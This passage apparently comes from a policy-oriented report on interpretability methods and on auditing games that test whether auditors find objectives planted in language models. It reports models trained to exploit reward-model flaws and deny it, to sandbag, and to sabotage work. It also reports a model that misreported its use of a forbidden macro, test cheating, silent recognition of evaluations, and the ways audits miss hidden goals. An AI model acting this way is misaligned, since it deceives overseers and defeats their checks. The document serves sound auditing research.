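The same researchers tested a popular account of how small models continue a repeated phrase. If "Aunt Sally" has already appeared and "Aunt" appears again, a component supposedly finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies what followed it. In a two-layer model, this account recovered only 35% of the performance, so it left out most of the mechanism. Recovery rose to 86% when the researchers let the component match three tokens in a row and added several other paths.

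### An explanation that names the whole model

A developer could pass causal scrubbing with the vaguest possible explanation. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger points out that the test would accept the claim that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. Causal scrubbing replaces only the parts that the explanation calls irrelevant, so in this case it would replace nothing and the score would be 100%. The test checks whether the named parts are sufficient to produce the behaviour, not whether they are necessary.

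A reply to Hubinger's post described a remedy that Redwood's researchers were trying. They let a program search for the explanation that minimises

loss after scrubbing + *λ* × size of the explanation

where size means how many dimensions of the model's main internal channel the explanation claims for the behaviour, and *λ* sets the price of each one. The whole model then pays the highest possible price. To stop developers from saving on size by leaving out things that matter, an adversary may put back any part that the explanation dismissed. If that noticeably changes the predictions, the explanation fails. The person who described the scheme admitted that it doesn't address every concern.

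An adversary would also help catch false explanations, some of which score well. A model may follow a rule of thumb and have a second circuit that suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. If the sample contains only cases where the rule works, the second circuit only makes the model perform worse on it. Redwood Research notes that an explanation that ignores the second circuit can therefore look better than it should, and the researchers may believe they have explained everything. The adversary could point out the missing circuit.

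Causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the sample. Suppose a developer claims that a component checks whether the agent has permission, when it really checks whether a monitor is running. If the agent has permission in exactly those examples where a monitor is running, both claims get the same score, and the test cannot show whether the agent is obeying a rule or avoiding getting caught.

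### What a recovery score of 90% means

The percentages above come from a recovery score,

(*L*₀ − *L*ₑ) / (*L*₀ − *L*ₘ)

where *L*ₘ is the loss of the full model, *L*₀ is the loss when the relevant information has been destroyed, and *L*ₑ is the loss when only the explained part works. If *L*ₘ is 2.0, *L*₀ is 10 and *L*ₑ is 2.8, the score is 7.2/8, or 90%.

The missing 10% matters because a language model with a loss of 2.8 is far weaker than one with a loss of 2.0. It gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 6%, compared with 14%. On Pachocki's scale, a fall of about 0.2 separates GPT-3.5 from models with transformative abilities, and the explanation in this example falls short by 0.8. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but the missing 10% could easily include whatever makes a modern model worth worrying about.

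The score also depends heavily on the baseline. A loss of 10 is close to that of guessing at random from 50,000 tokens, so an explanation gets a lot of credit for capturing the easy parts of language. If the assessor used a weakened model with a loss of 4 as the baseline, the same explanation would score 1.2/2, or 60%. A rule that sets a pass mark in percent must therefore specify the baseline, and should also limit the gap *L*ₑ − *L*ₘ.

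Some of the people who invented causal scrubbing came to doubt what its percentages show. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, one of them admitted after a few months to being unsure whether such percentages describe explanations that are mostly right or basically wrong. Buck Shlegeris, another author, later doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He said the group had abandoned interpretability because of the results. One commenter disagreed, worrying that the method sets the bar too high for a legitimate circuit.

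The comments also suggest that researchers would do better to use the score to search for explanations, and then judge those explanations by what they make possible, such as constructing inputs that fool the model. This test would suit a regulator because a successful attack is easy to verify.

### Tracing a production model

Causal scrubbing needs an explanation to test, and explanations are hard to find in a large model. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published two companion papers on a method for finding them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model.

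A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and layers of neurons, which process it at each token. The researchers train a substitute for the neurons, made of features that a person can often name. For Haiku, they used 30 million features, with a couple of hundred active at any one token. The replacement model is the original model with this substitute in place of its neurons.

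Because the substitute is imperfect, they correct it separately for each prompt. They add "error nodes" that make up the difference from the original activations, and they copy the original model's attention patterns unchanged. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The researchers can then calculate how much each active feature *s* contributes to a later feature *t*,

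contribution = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

and draw these contributions as an attribution graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. The full graph can have millions of connections, so a program prunes it to the most influential ones and a person groups related features together.

Amodei's Dallas example comes from this work. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had the expected path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", but also a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model was apparently both working out the answer and partly recalling it.

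A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This last test is quite persuasive because changing one intermediate step in the original model produced the specific new answer that the explanation predicts.

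The method gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is a rough impression, and they say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues provide some harder numbers:

- In a smaller, 18-layer model, the uncorrected replacement model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest ones.
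- On one example graph, features rather than error nodes supplied 80% of the important inputs. The stricter replacement score, which rewards explanations with no gaps along the way, was 0.61.
- When the researchers disturbed a feature, the corrected replacement and the original still reacted fairly similarly one layer later, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers.

Copying the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. For example, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

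Explaining circuits also takes a lot of time. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. Each circuit graph explains a single output token. At three hours per graph, analyzing a modest agent run of 10,000 tokens would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. Most tokens are routine and wouldn't need to be traced, but someone would still have to know which ones matter.

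Outsiders can try the method on models with public weights, using the software in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). For a closed model, an assessor would need the developer's cooperation.

### Training models that are easier to read

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

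The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some code. For each task, a program removed as many components as it could while keeping the loss below a target. It removed a component by freezing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit and kept the rest of the model, performance on the task collapsed.

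One of the most complete circuit explanations covers the task of closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another signals whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model predicts the closing mark.

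A second circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. The researchers found that the model averages its bracket signal over all the text so far instead of counting the brackets. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Using an explanation to find a fault that can be demonstrated is the kind of practical check that Redwood's researchers had asked for.

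Explaining these circuits is still a tiny step compared with explaining an agent. Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a researcher-day. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. The researchers could not scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they don't expect such models will ever reach the frontier.

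Work in 2026 did more to make weight-sparse transformers readable than to make them larger. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models. One of the models tested is a sparse coding transformer of the kind OpenAI built.

The most promising idea for a rule about agents comes from a side project in the OpenAI paper. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and carried the change across, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type of quotation mark. A second experiment worked less well. The researchers suggest building a bridged sparse model only for a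 narrow set of situations that involve deception, refusal or goal-seeking. An assessor with a list of forbidden failures could ask for such a model, but so far the bridges have only been tested on punctuation.

### Comparing methods on the same tasks

For years, each group of researchers tested its circuits in its own way. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) says these ad hoc evaluations made progress hard to measure. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) addresses this problem with the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has four tasks and five models. One track compares ways of finding the components and connections that matter most for a task. The other compares ways of locating a particular variable in the activations, where sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

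The circuit track deals with explanation size neatly. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a method's best circuit that uses a fraction *k* of the model, the score is based on the area under the curve,

∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*

so a method has to do well with small circuits too. Naming the whole model earns full marks only at *k* = 1, which adds nothing to the area. In a competition on the benchmark, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports, entrants improved their results by combining several methods and by discarding components whose effect on the behaviour was unstable.

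Methods for finding circuits are improving steadily and measurably. But a circuit on this track is a list of parts, so a method can rank first without anyone knowing what the parts do. A regulator could use the benchmark to decide which tools to trust, though a high rank wouldn't show that a developer understands its agent.

### Explaining very small networks completely

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, thinks the field has spent too much effort on partial explanations of huge models. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights, but did not succeed.

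ARC has an unusually strict standard for an explanation, which should let a researcher calculate the network's accuracy from its weights without simply running it on many examples. The calculation must also be at least as precise as random sampling with the same computing power. This is hard to achieve because sampling needs so little computing power. For a network with accuracy *p*, the expected squared error after *n* random runs is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The 432-weight network is right 95.3% of the time, and 10,000 runs would typically measure that to within about 0.2 percentage points.

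The group spent most of its time on networks that find the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 weights and handles two numbers. ARC divided all possible inputs into regions where the network reduces to a simple linear formula. In four regions the formula always gives the right answer. In the other two it depends on a pair of coefficients that ought to be equal but differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, which leads to an error rate of about

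1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 in 13,000

and this is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to match it.

ARC also judges whether an explanation is full by counting, in bits, the surprising facts about the weights that a researcher had to check. Here the signs and sizes of the weights accounted for 14 bits, comparing coefficients in the four easy regions for 4, and the near-equality in the other two for 22. The total of 40 is plausibly about as much information as training had to put into the network. Listing every weight of a large model would take an enormous number of bits, so this standard also prevents a developer from passing by naming everything.

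The 432-weight network handles ten numbers with 16 neurons. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number up to the step before last. The other eleven are too densely connected for the same approach to work. The researchers used what they had learned to build a different network by hand that reaches 99% accuracy, but they still couldn't explain the trained one. Knowing how a task can be done may therefore not be enough to explain how a particular model does it.

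ARC has challenged others to estimate this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard success on most of its larger networks as a major breakthrough. Several readers soon described more of the neurons, but those descriptions do not yet amount to an estimate of the network's accuracy. In a separate 2026 contest, ARC switched to networks with random weights as a first step towards trained ones.

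Beyond these puzzles, ARC ultimately wants to answer questions about agent safety, such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Unlike a behavioural test, a calculation from the weights would not depend on fooling the system. But ARC wants an algorithm to do the calculation, and perhaps nobody would be able to follow it. A developer could then have good grounds to expect its agent to be safe without being able to explain why, so it would fail a requirement that demands both good grounds and an explanation.

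### Measuring progress

Three measures would show whether circuit research is getting closer to a usable test: the share of behaviours it can explain, the size of the models it works on, and the human time it takes.

| Approach | Share of behaviours explained | Size of model | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graphs (Lindsey and colleagues) | Some insight on about a quarter of prompts tried | A commercial model | A few hours per short prompt |
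| Sparse-weight transformers (Gao and colleagues) | 3 of 20 simple tasks, by hand | At most tens of millions of nonzero weights | About a day per circuit |
| Small networks (ARC) | Nearly everything the network does | 32 weights | No published figure |

The approach that works on a commercial model explains the least of it. A record on one measure therefore means little if another measure got worse, and an official who wants to track progress should hold two of the measures fixed and watch the third. For instance, the official could track how many hours it takes to explain nine out of ten refusals in a model of a given size, to a given loss. Human time will probably fall fastest, because AI systems can do more of the tracing. Gao and colleagues suspect that such automation first needs better building blocks, in which a model's computation is simpler to describe. Researchers may also turn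 to other goals. According to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus away from full explanation in December 2026.

Even excellent scores on all three measures would describe only the average case. Suppose a circuit becomes active in one text in a million and raises the loss there by 5. Leaving it out of the explanation would change the average loss by 0.000005 and lower the recovery score in the earlier example from 100% to 99.99994%. Because of the penalty on size, the smaller explanation without the circuit would score better overall. Only the adversary could reveal the omission, and only after finding a text that activates the circuit.

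In a comment under *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger notes that causal scrubbing always needs some set of inputs to average over. He suggests using the entire training data, which would at least stop a developer from choosing a convenient sample, but he isn't sure this would solve the problem. An agent working on live websites will also encounter situations that weren't in its training data.

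The gaps are also probably more common on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's response to a malware request that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitalization. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The replacement model had learned from ordinary text and imitated the original poorly on such unusual text. An assessor who picks prompts at random will rarely test prompts like this, even though an adversary would try them first.

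## Testing whether auditors can find hidden objectives

In an auditing game, the adversary has a formal role as the red team, which plants a hidden objective in a model for a blue team to find. Because the red team knows the objective, a referee can mark the blue team's findings right or wrong. Circuit explanations of large models can rarely be marked this way, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

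### How the game works

The games so far follow roughly the same steps:

1. The red team trains the objective into a model and runs its own tests to confirm that the model acts on it. It may also prepare harmless models, so that the blue team cannot win by accusing everything.
2. The blue team receives the models. The rules state what it may use, which ranges from conversation alone to the model's internals, its training data, or permission to train it further.
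3. The blue team investigates until its time runs out.
4. It reports what it found and how confident it is.
5. A referee compares the report with what the red team did.

Audit results depend heavily on what counts as a find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute with a strict definition. To win, the blue team had to assign at least 90% probability of guilt to every guilty model and at most 50% to every harmless one, and the referee had to rate its evidence at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of test models, uses a looser definition. The auditor submits ten guesses about a model's hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counts as a find. An auditor could therefore score well while giving a regulator nine false accusations for every true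 one.

### Anthropic's game

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic, which several later games build on. The planted objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which imitate human ratings and are often used to score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 such flaws, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on text that presented the flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

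The model also exploited the other five, along with new flaws that the researchers introduced during testing. The behaviours had nothing in common except that, according to what the model had learned, reward models would score them highly, so the researchers could be fairly sure that it was pursuing a high score rather than repeating 47 separate habits. They also trained it not to admit this goal.

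Four teams investigated the model, one of them without access to its training data. After some open-ended work, each team learned about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams with the training data succeeded, and the fourth failed.

The teams chatted with the model and catalogued its odd answers. They asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the opening words of its answers, which sometimes led it to reveal that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. But they made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. They could then read the list of flaws or ask the model for it.

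The best-performing team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which sparse autoencoder features became active, and found one for flaws in reward models. Anthropic found the incriminating documents just as well without looking inside the model, by using the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search of the training data.

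Interpretability did help explain a particular action. Suppose an auditor wants to know why the model put chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for the recipe only turns up other recipes. But while the model writes the recipe, features for flaws in reward models are active alongside features for cooking, and switching the reward-model features on and off shows that they help cause the model to add chocolate. An auditor could find out what the model had learned by reading the data, then use the features to connect it to this action. Anthropic still concluded that the work didn't settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

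Four teams are also too few to establish a detection rate. With three successes out of four, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, and the teams did not have equal access.

### Automated auditors

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI auditor from scratch as often as they like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes giving the same game to an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, since the researchers also used this game to develop it.

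Bricken and colleagues built two other agents. One searches for troubling behaviour in hundreds of parallel conversations. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged. The other has an easier task, because a researcher has already named the behaviour it must test for. The tests it built distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs.

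AuditBench made the target models more varied. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the models not to confess it, which gives 56 models. They report that, without the training against confession, models that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, while those that had learned from example conversations did so about 9% of the time. The tougher version of the training against confession cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

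The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one more tool. It made 16 attempts on each target with each set of tools.

| What the auditor had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A helper model that writes many passages for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write users' messages | 53.2% |
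| A helper model that writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in staged scenarios | 30.9% |
| A version of the target with its activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools examines the target's internals. Tools that examine internals helped only with the easiest targets, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the tougher training against confession, they made the auditor perform slightly worse. This complicates an understanding requirement, because a developer could pass an auditing test mainly by asking the model clever questions.

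The way a behaviour was planted also had a large effect on how often the auditor succeeded. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of target and 22.2% with the hardest. With the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring objective would resemble.

Even good evidence did not always lead the auditor to the right answer. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the listed tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which led the auditor to follow false leads. The tools helped more with a target that was quietly sceptical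 of AI regulation. Using conversation alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. Adding sparse autoencoders raised that to 8, and adding an activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But the auditor succeeded in 15 attempts with the helper that writes openings for answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may make better use of such tools. Their auditor, Haiku 4.5, is far weaker than the models of late 2026, which partly explains the low scores. The same progress will produce models that are better at hiding things.

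### Games with harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark cannot measure how often auditors wrongly flag a harmless model. The UK AI Security Institute's game could measure this. It focused on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test. Hubinger's design would require too little understanding of a sandbagging model, because the model would seem less capable than it is.

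The blue team of three or four people received five models. One underperformed on a wide range of tasks, another only on hacking exercises, and three were harmless, though the red team had given some of them odd habits to attract suspicion. In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and read their activations but not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the two or three expected on average from tossing a coin. It accused all three harmless models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed" was the one that underperformed most widely.

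In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on correct answers. A single worked example sharply improved the scores of the model the team had wanted to deploy, and the team raised its estimate that this model was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the harmless models, but it now missed the model that underperformed on hacking exercises because it ran out of time to train that model on the relevant task. Its final score was two out of five.

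Taylor and colleagues later confirmed that training on one correct example from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. The result supports Hubinger's point that training can uncover hidden capability, though not hidden aims. A regulator could require a small amount of this training before each capability test. Taylor and colleagues also caution that ten models, including those in a trial game, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

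Anthropic's auditors did much better in January 2026 on models that made no effort to hide. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless ones. A researcher who normally audits Anthropic's models had two hours and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated auditing agent. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs.

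On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three. It had flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of them, many of which showed other minor misbehaviour. The researcher caught those two by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. Treutlein and colleagues expect models would be much harder to catch if their sabotage looked like honest mistakes or if they behaved well whenever they recognised an audit.

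### Putting activations into words

In 2025, the team without training data failed. An auditor of a real model may have too much training data to search, or none that describes the problem, so a tool that needs only the model's activations would be valuable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced such a tool.

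A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the target model:

1. The verbaliser receives the target's activations at one layer and one token, a long list of numbers *h*, and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
2. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to work out the original numbers. Its estimate is *ĥ*.
3. A program measures the error, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.
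4. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The idea is that a description must contain a lot of information about the activations if someone can rebuild them from it. Nothing in the procedure requires readable English, though, and in early experiments the text sometimes turned to gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both models on ordinary summaries of text written by another AI model. They report quality as

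1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation)

so 0 means that the text adds nothing and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The score is about 0.3–0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

To check that the descriptions relate to what the model does, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activations at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

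The tool has also helped in audits of commercial models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which only the prompts had been translated into English. Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a program after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. Its written output gave no reason, but the descriptions referred to misleading a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that auditors used the tool again on Claude Opus 4.8 and found more unspoken reasoning about graders.

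Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the 2025 game with an AI auditor. Using the new tool and ordinary conversation, the auditor could identify the model's objective without any training data. Earlier tools had not reliably made this possible, and sparse autoencoders trained on generic text did not reliably help. The new autoencoder had never processed the documents about the 52 flaws, but it began as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of them.

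The tool exposed the objective when it read a layer just before the middle of the model, but not one two-thirds of the way through. When the auditor could search only the early training data that contained the documents, plain search worked well and the new tool didn't improve on it.

### Recognising a test without mentioning it

An audit is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Developers usually look for this evaluation awareness in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified test situations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone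 who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested but didn't say so. The tool described the model's activations at 50 random tokens of each response, and they flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 transcripts of real programming work (4%), both of which were conversations about designing tests. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 sets of test questions, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In one scenario that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, it declined without expressing suspicion in writing, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

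Nobody can directly check what the model recognised, so the researchers tested whether their measure moved in the right direction. It rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of testing and fell when they pushed the other way. Rewriting test questions to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tests, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model suspected a test 20% of the time. Across the whole blackmail scenario, the tool even flagged fewer responses than reading the written reasoning did, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

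Other methods have given mixed results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test material from ordinary use in all six models examined, though more than 93.9% of responses contained no mention of a test. However, a probe can learn to recognise the style of test questions even if the model has not recognised them as a test. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to include a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test. None of the probes, activation oracles or other readouts they tried could reliably predict the symbol, even though the model relied on conspicuous clues. They did not try natural language autoencoders, which would be an obvious next step.

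### How far to trust the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often make false statements. For a text about Korean royal history, one description named a historical record that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read. Claims about the model's own reasoning matter most to an auditor, but there is usually nothing to check them against.

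A good reconstruction score does not guarantee that a description is accurate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports this with an experiment. The true description of an activation beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat fluent alternatives containing one, two or four false claims only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

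Researchers have found partial remedies. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which another model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the reward so that a description has to account for the whole range of activations it could fit, which slowed the growth of false claims.

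More training can make a verbaliser less useful to an auditor. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments on a small open model, every measure improved at first, but the verbaliser later became worse at revealing some kinds of hidden information while reconstruction kept improving. It had apparently replaced facts that would interest an auditor with facts that help to rebuild the numbers.

The computation required is another obstacle to auditing agents. The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. An agent that works for hours produces far more than that, so the auditor has to choose which tokens to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest explanations, then confirming those explanations by other means.

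### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose a blue team finds all 30 of 30 planted objectives. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it misses a fraction *m* of objectives, the chance of finding all 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰. This falls to 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

so a perfect score on 30 models only shows, with 95% confidence, that the team misses fewer than about 10%. To show a miss rate under 1%, the number of models *n* must satisfy 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires 299 finds without a miss. If the team misses one, it needs about 470 models in total.

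Auditing 299 models would take about 9,600 person-hours, or nearly five working years, at the pace of the sandbagging game's first phase (32 person-hours per model). AI auditors could do this far faster. Making 299 distinct objectives would be harder. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. A perfect score would imply a miss rate below about 5% if all 56 models counted as independent cases, but only below about 19% if each behaviour counted as one case.

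The miss rate also isn't the number a regulator most needs, which is the chance that a model has a hidden objective after an audit has found nothing. That depends on how likely a hidden objective was beforehand. Suppose 10% of models have one, an audit detects 75% of them, and it wrongly accuses 5% of harmless models. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
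| 100 models with a hidden objective | 75 | 25 |
| 900 harmless models | 45 | 855 |

The audit clears 880 models, 25 of which have a hidden objective, so a cleared model still has a 2.8% chance of having one. Of the 120 models the audit flags, 75 have a hidden objective, or about 63%. A clean audit reduces the risk by a factor of about three and a half, which is useful but may not be enough for an agent that could do great harm.

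This example is also optimistic. At the 22.2% success rate on AuditBench's hardest targets, with the same 5% false-alarm rate, a clean audit would only reduce the chance of a hidden objective from 10% to 8.3%. Nobody knows the true starting probability. If half of all models had a hidden objective, a clean result from the better audit would still leave a 21% chance. A rule should therefore state the detection and false-alarm rates it requires and the starting probability it assumes.

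### Planted and natural objectives

These calculations all assume that auditors find natural objectives as often as planted ones, but they may not. The targets in AuditBench were trained briefly on one narrow behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, which may make the planted behaviour easier to detect. In the 2025 game, a small set of documents contained the whole answer. A natural objective might develop gradually over millions of examples, with no document that describes it.

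The bias could also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so the models never had to plan it in writing. A model that developed the same habit by itself might reason about it in writing and reveal it, or it might resist auditors more cleverly. Nobody knows the size or even the direction of the bias, so a drafter can't correct for it with a safety margin.

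Auditors have also explained faults nobody planted, such as the replies in Russian. This is evidence that auditing can work on natural faults, but these were visible in the model's output before anyone looked inside, so the auditors only had to find the cause. A well-hidden objective offers no such starting point. It would be better for testers to make the planted objectives as varied and difficult as possible, and to judge auditors by their results on the hardest type instead of their average. A pass would then be more meaningful, although natural objectives could still be harder to find than planted ones.

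Another problem is that auditing games test the auditors and their tools rather than the model to be deployed. A team that finds every planted objective in last year's model still doesn't know whether this year's model has hidden objectives. Anthropic compares auditing games to the practice contests that computer security experts use to develop their skills and give assurances about real systems. The assurance an auditing game can give about a real model depends on how closely the practice model resembles it.

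A regulator could narrow this gap by having the red team plant objectives in copies of the model that the developer wants to release and hide the unmodified model among them. Treutlein and colleagues came close to this when they made their saboteurs from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and included that variant among the harmless models. Some of the other copies would need harmless extra training, so that the blue team couldn't pick out the unmodified model just because it lacked signs of tampering. The red team could also plant the kind of recklessness behind the 2026 break-ins.

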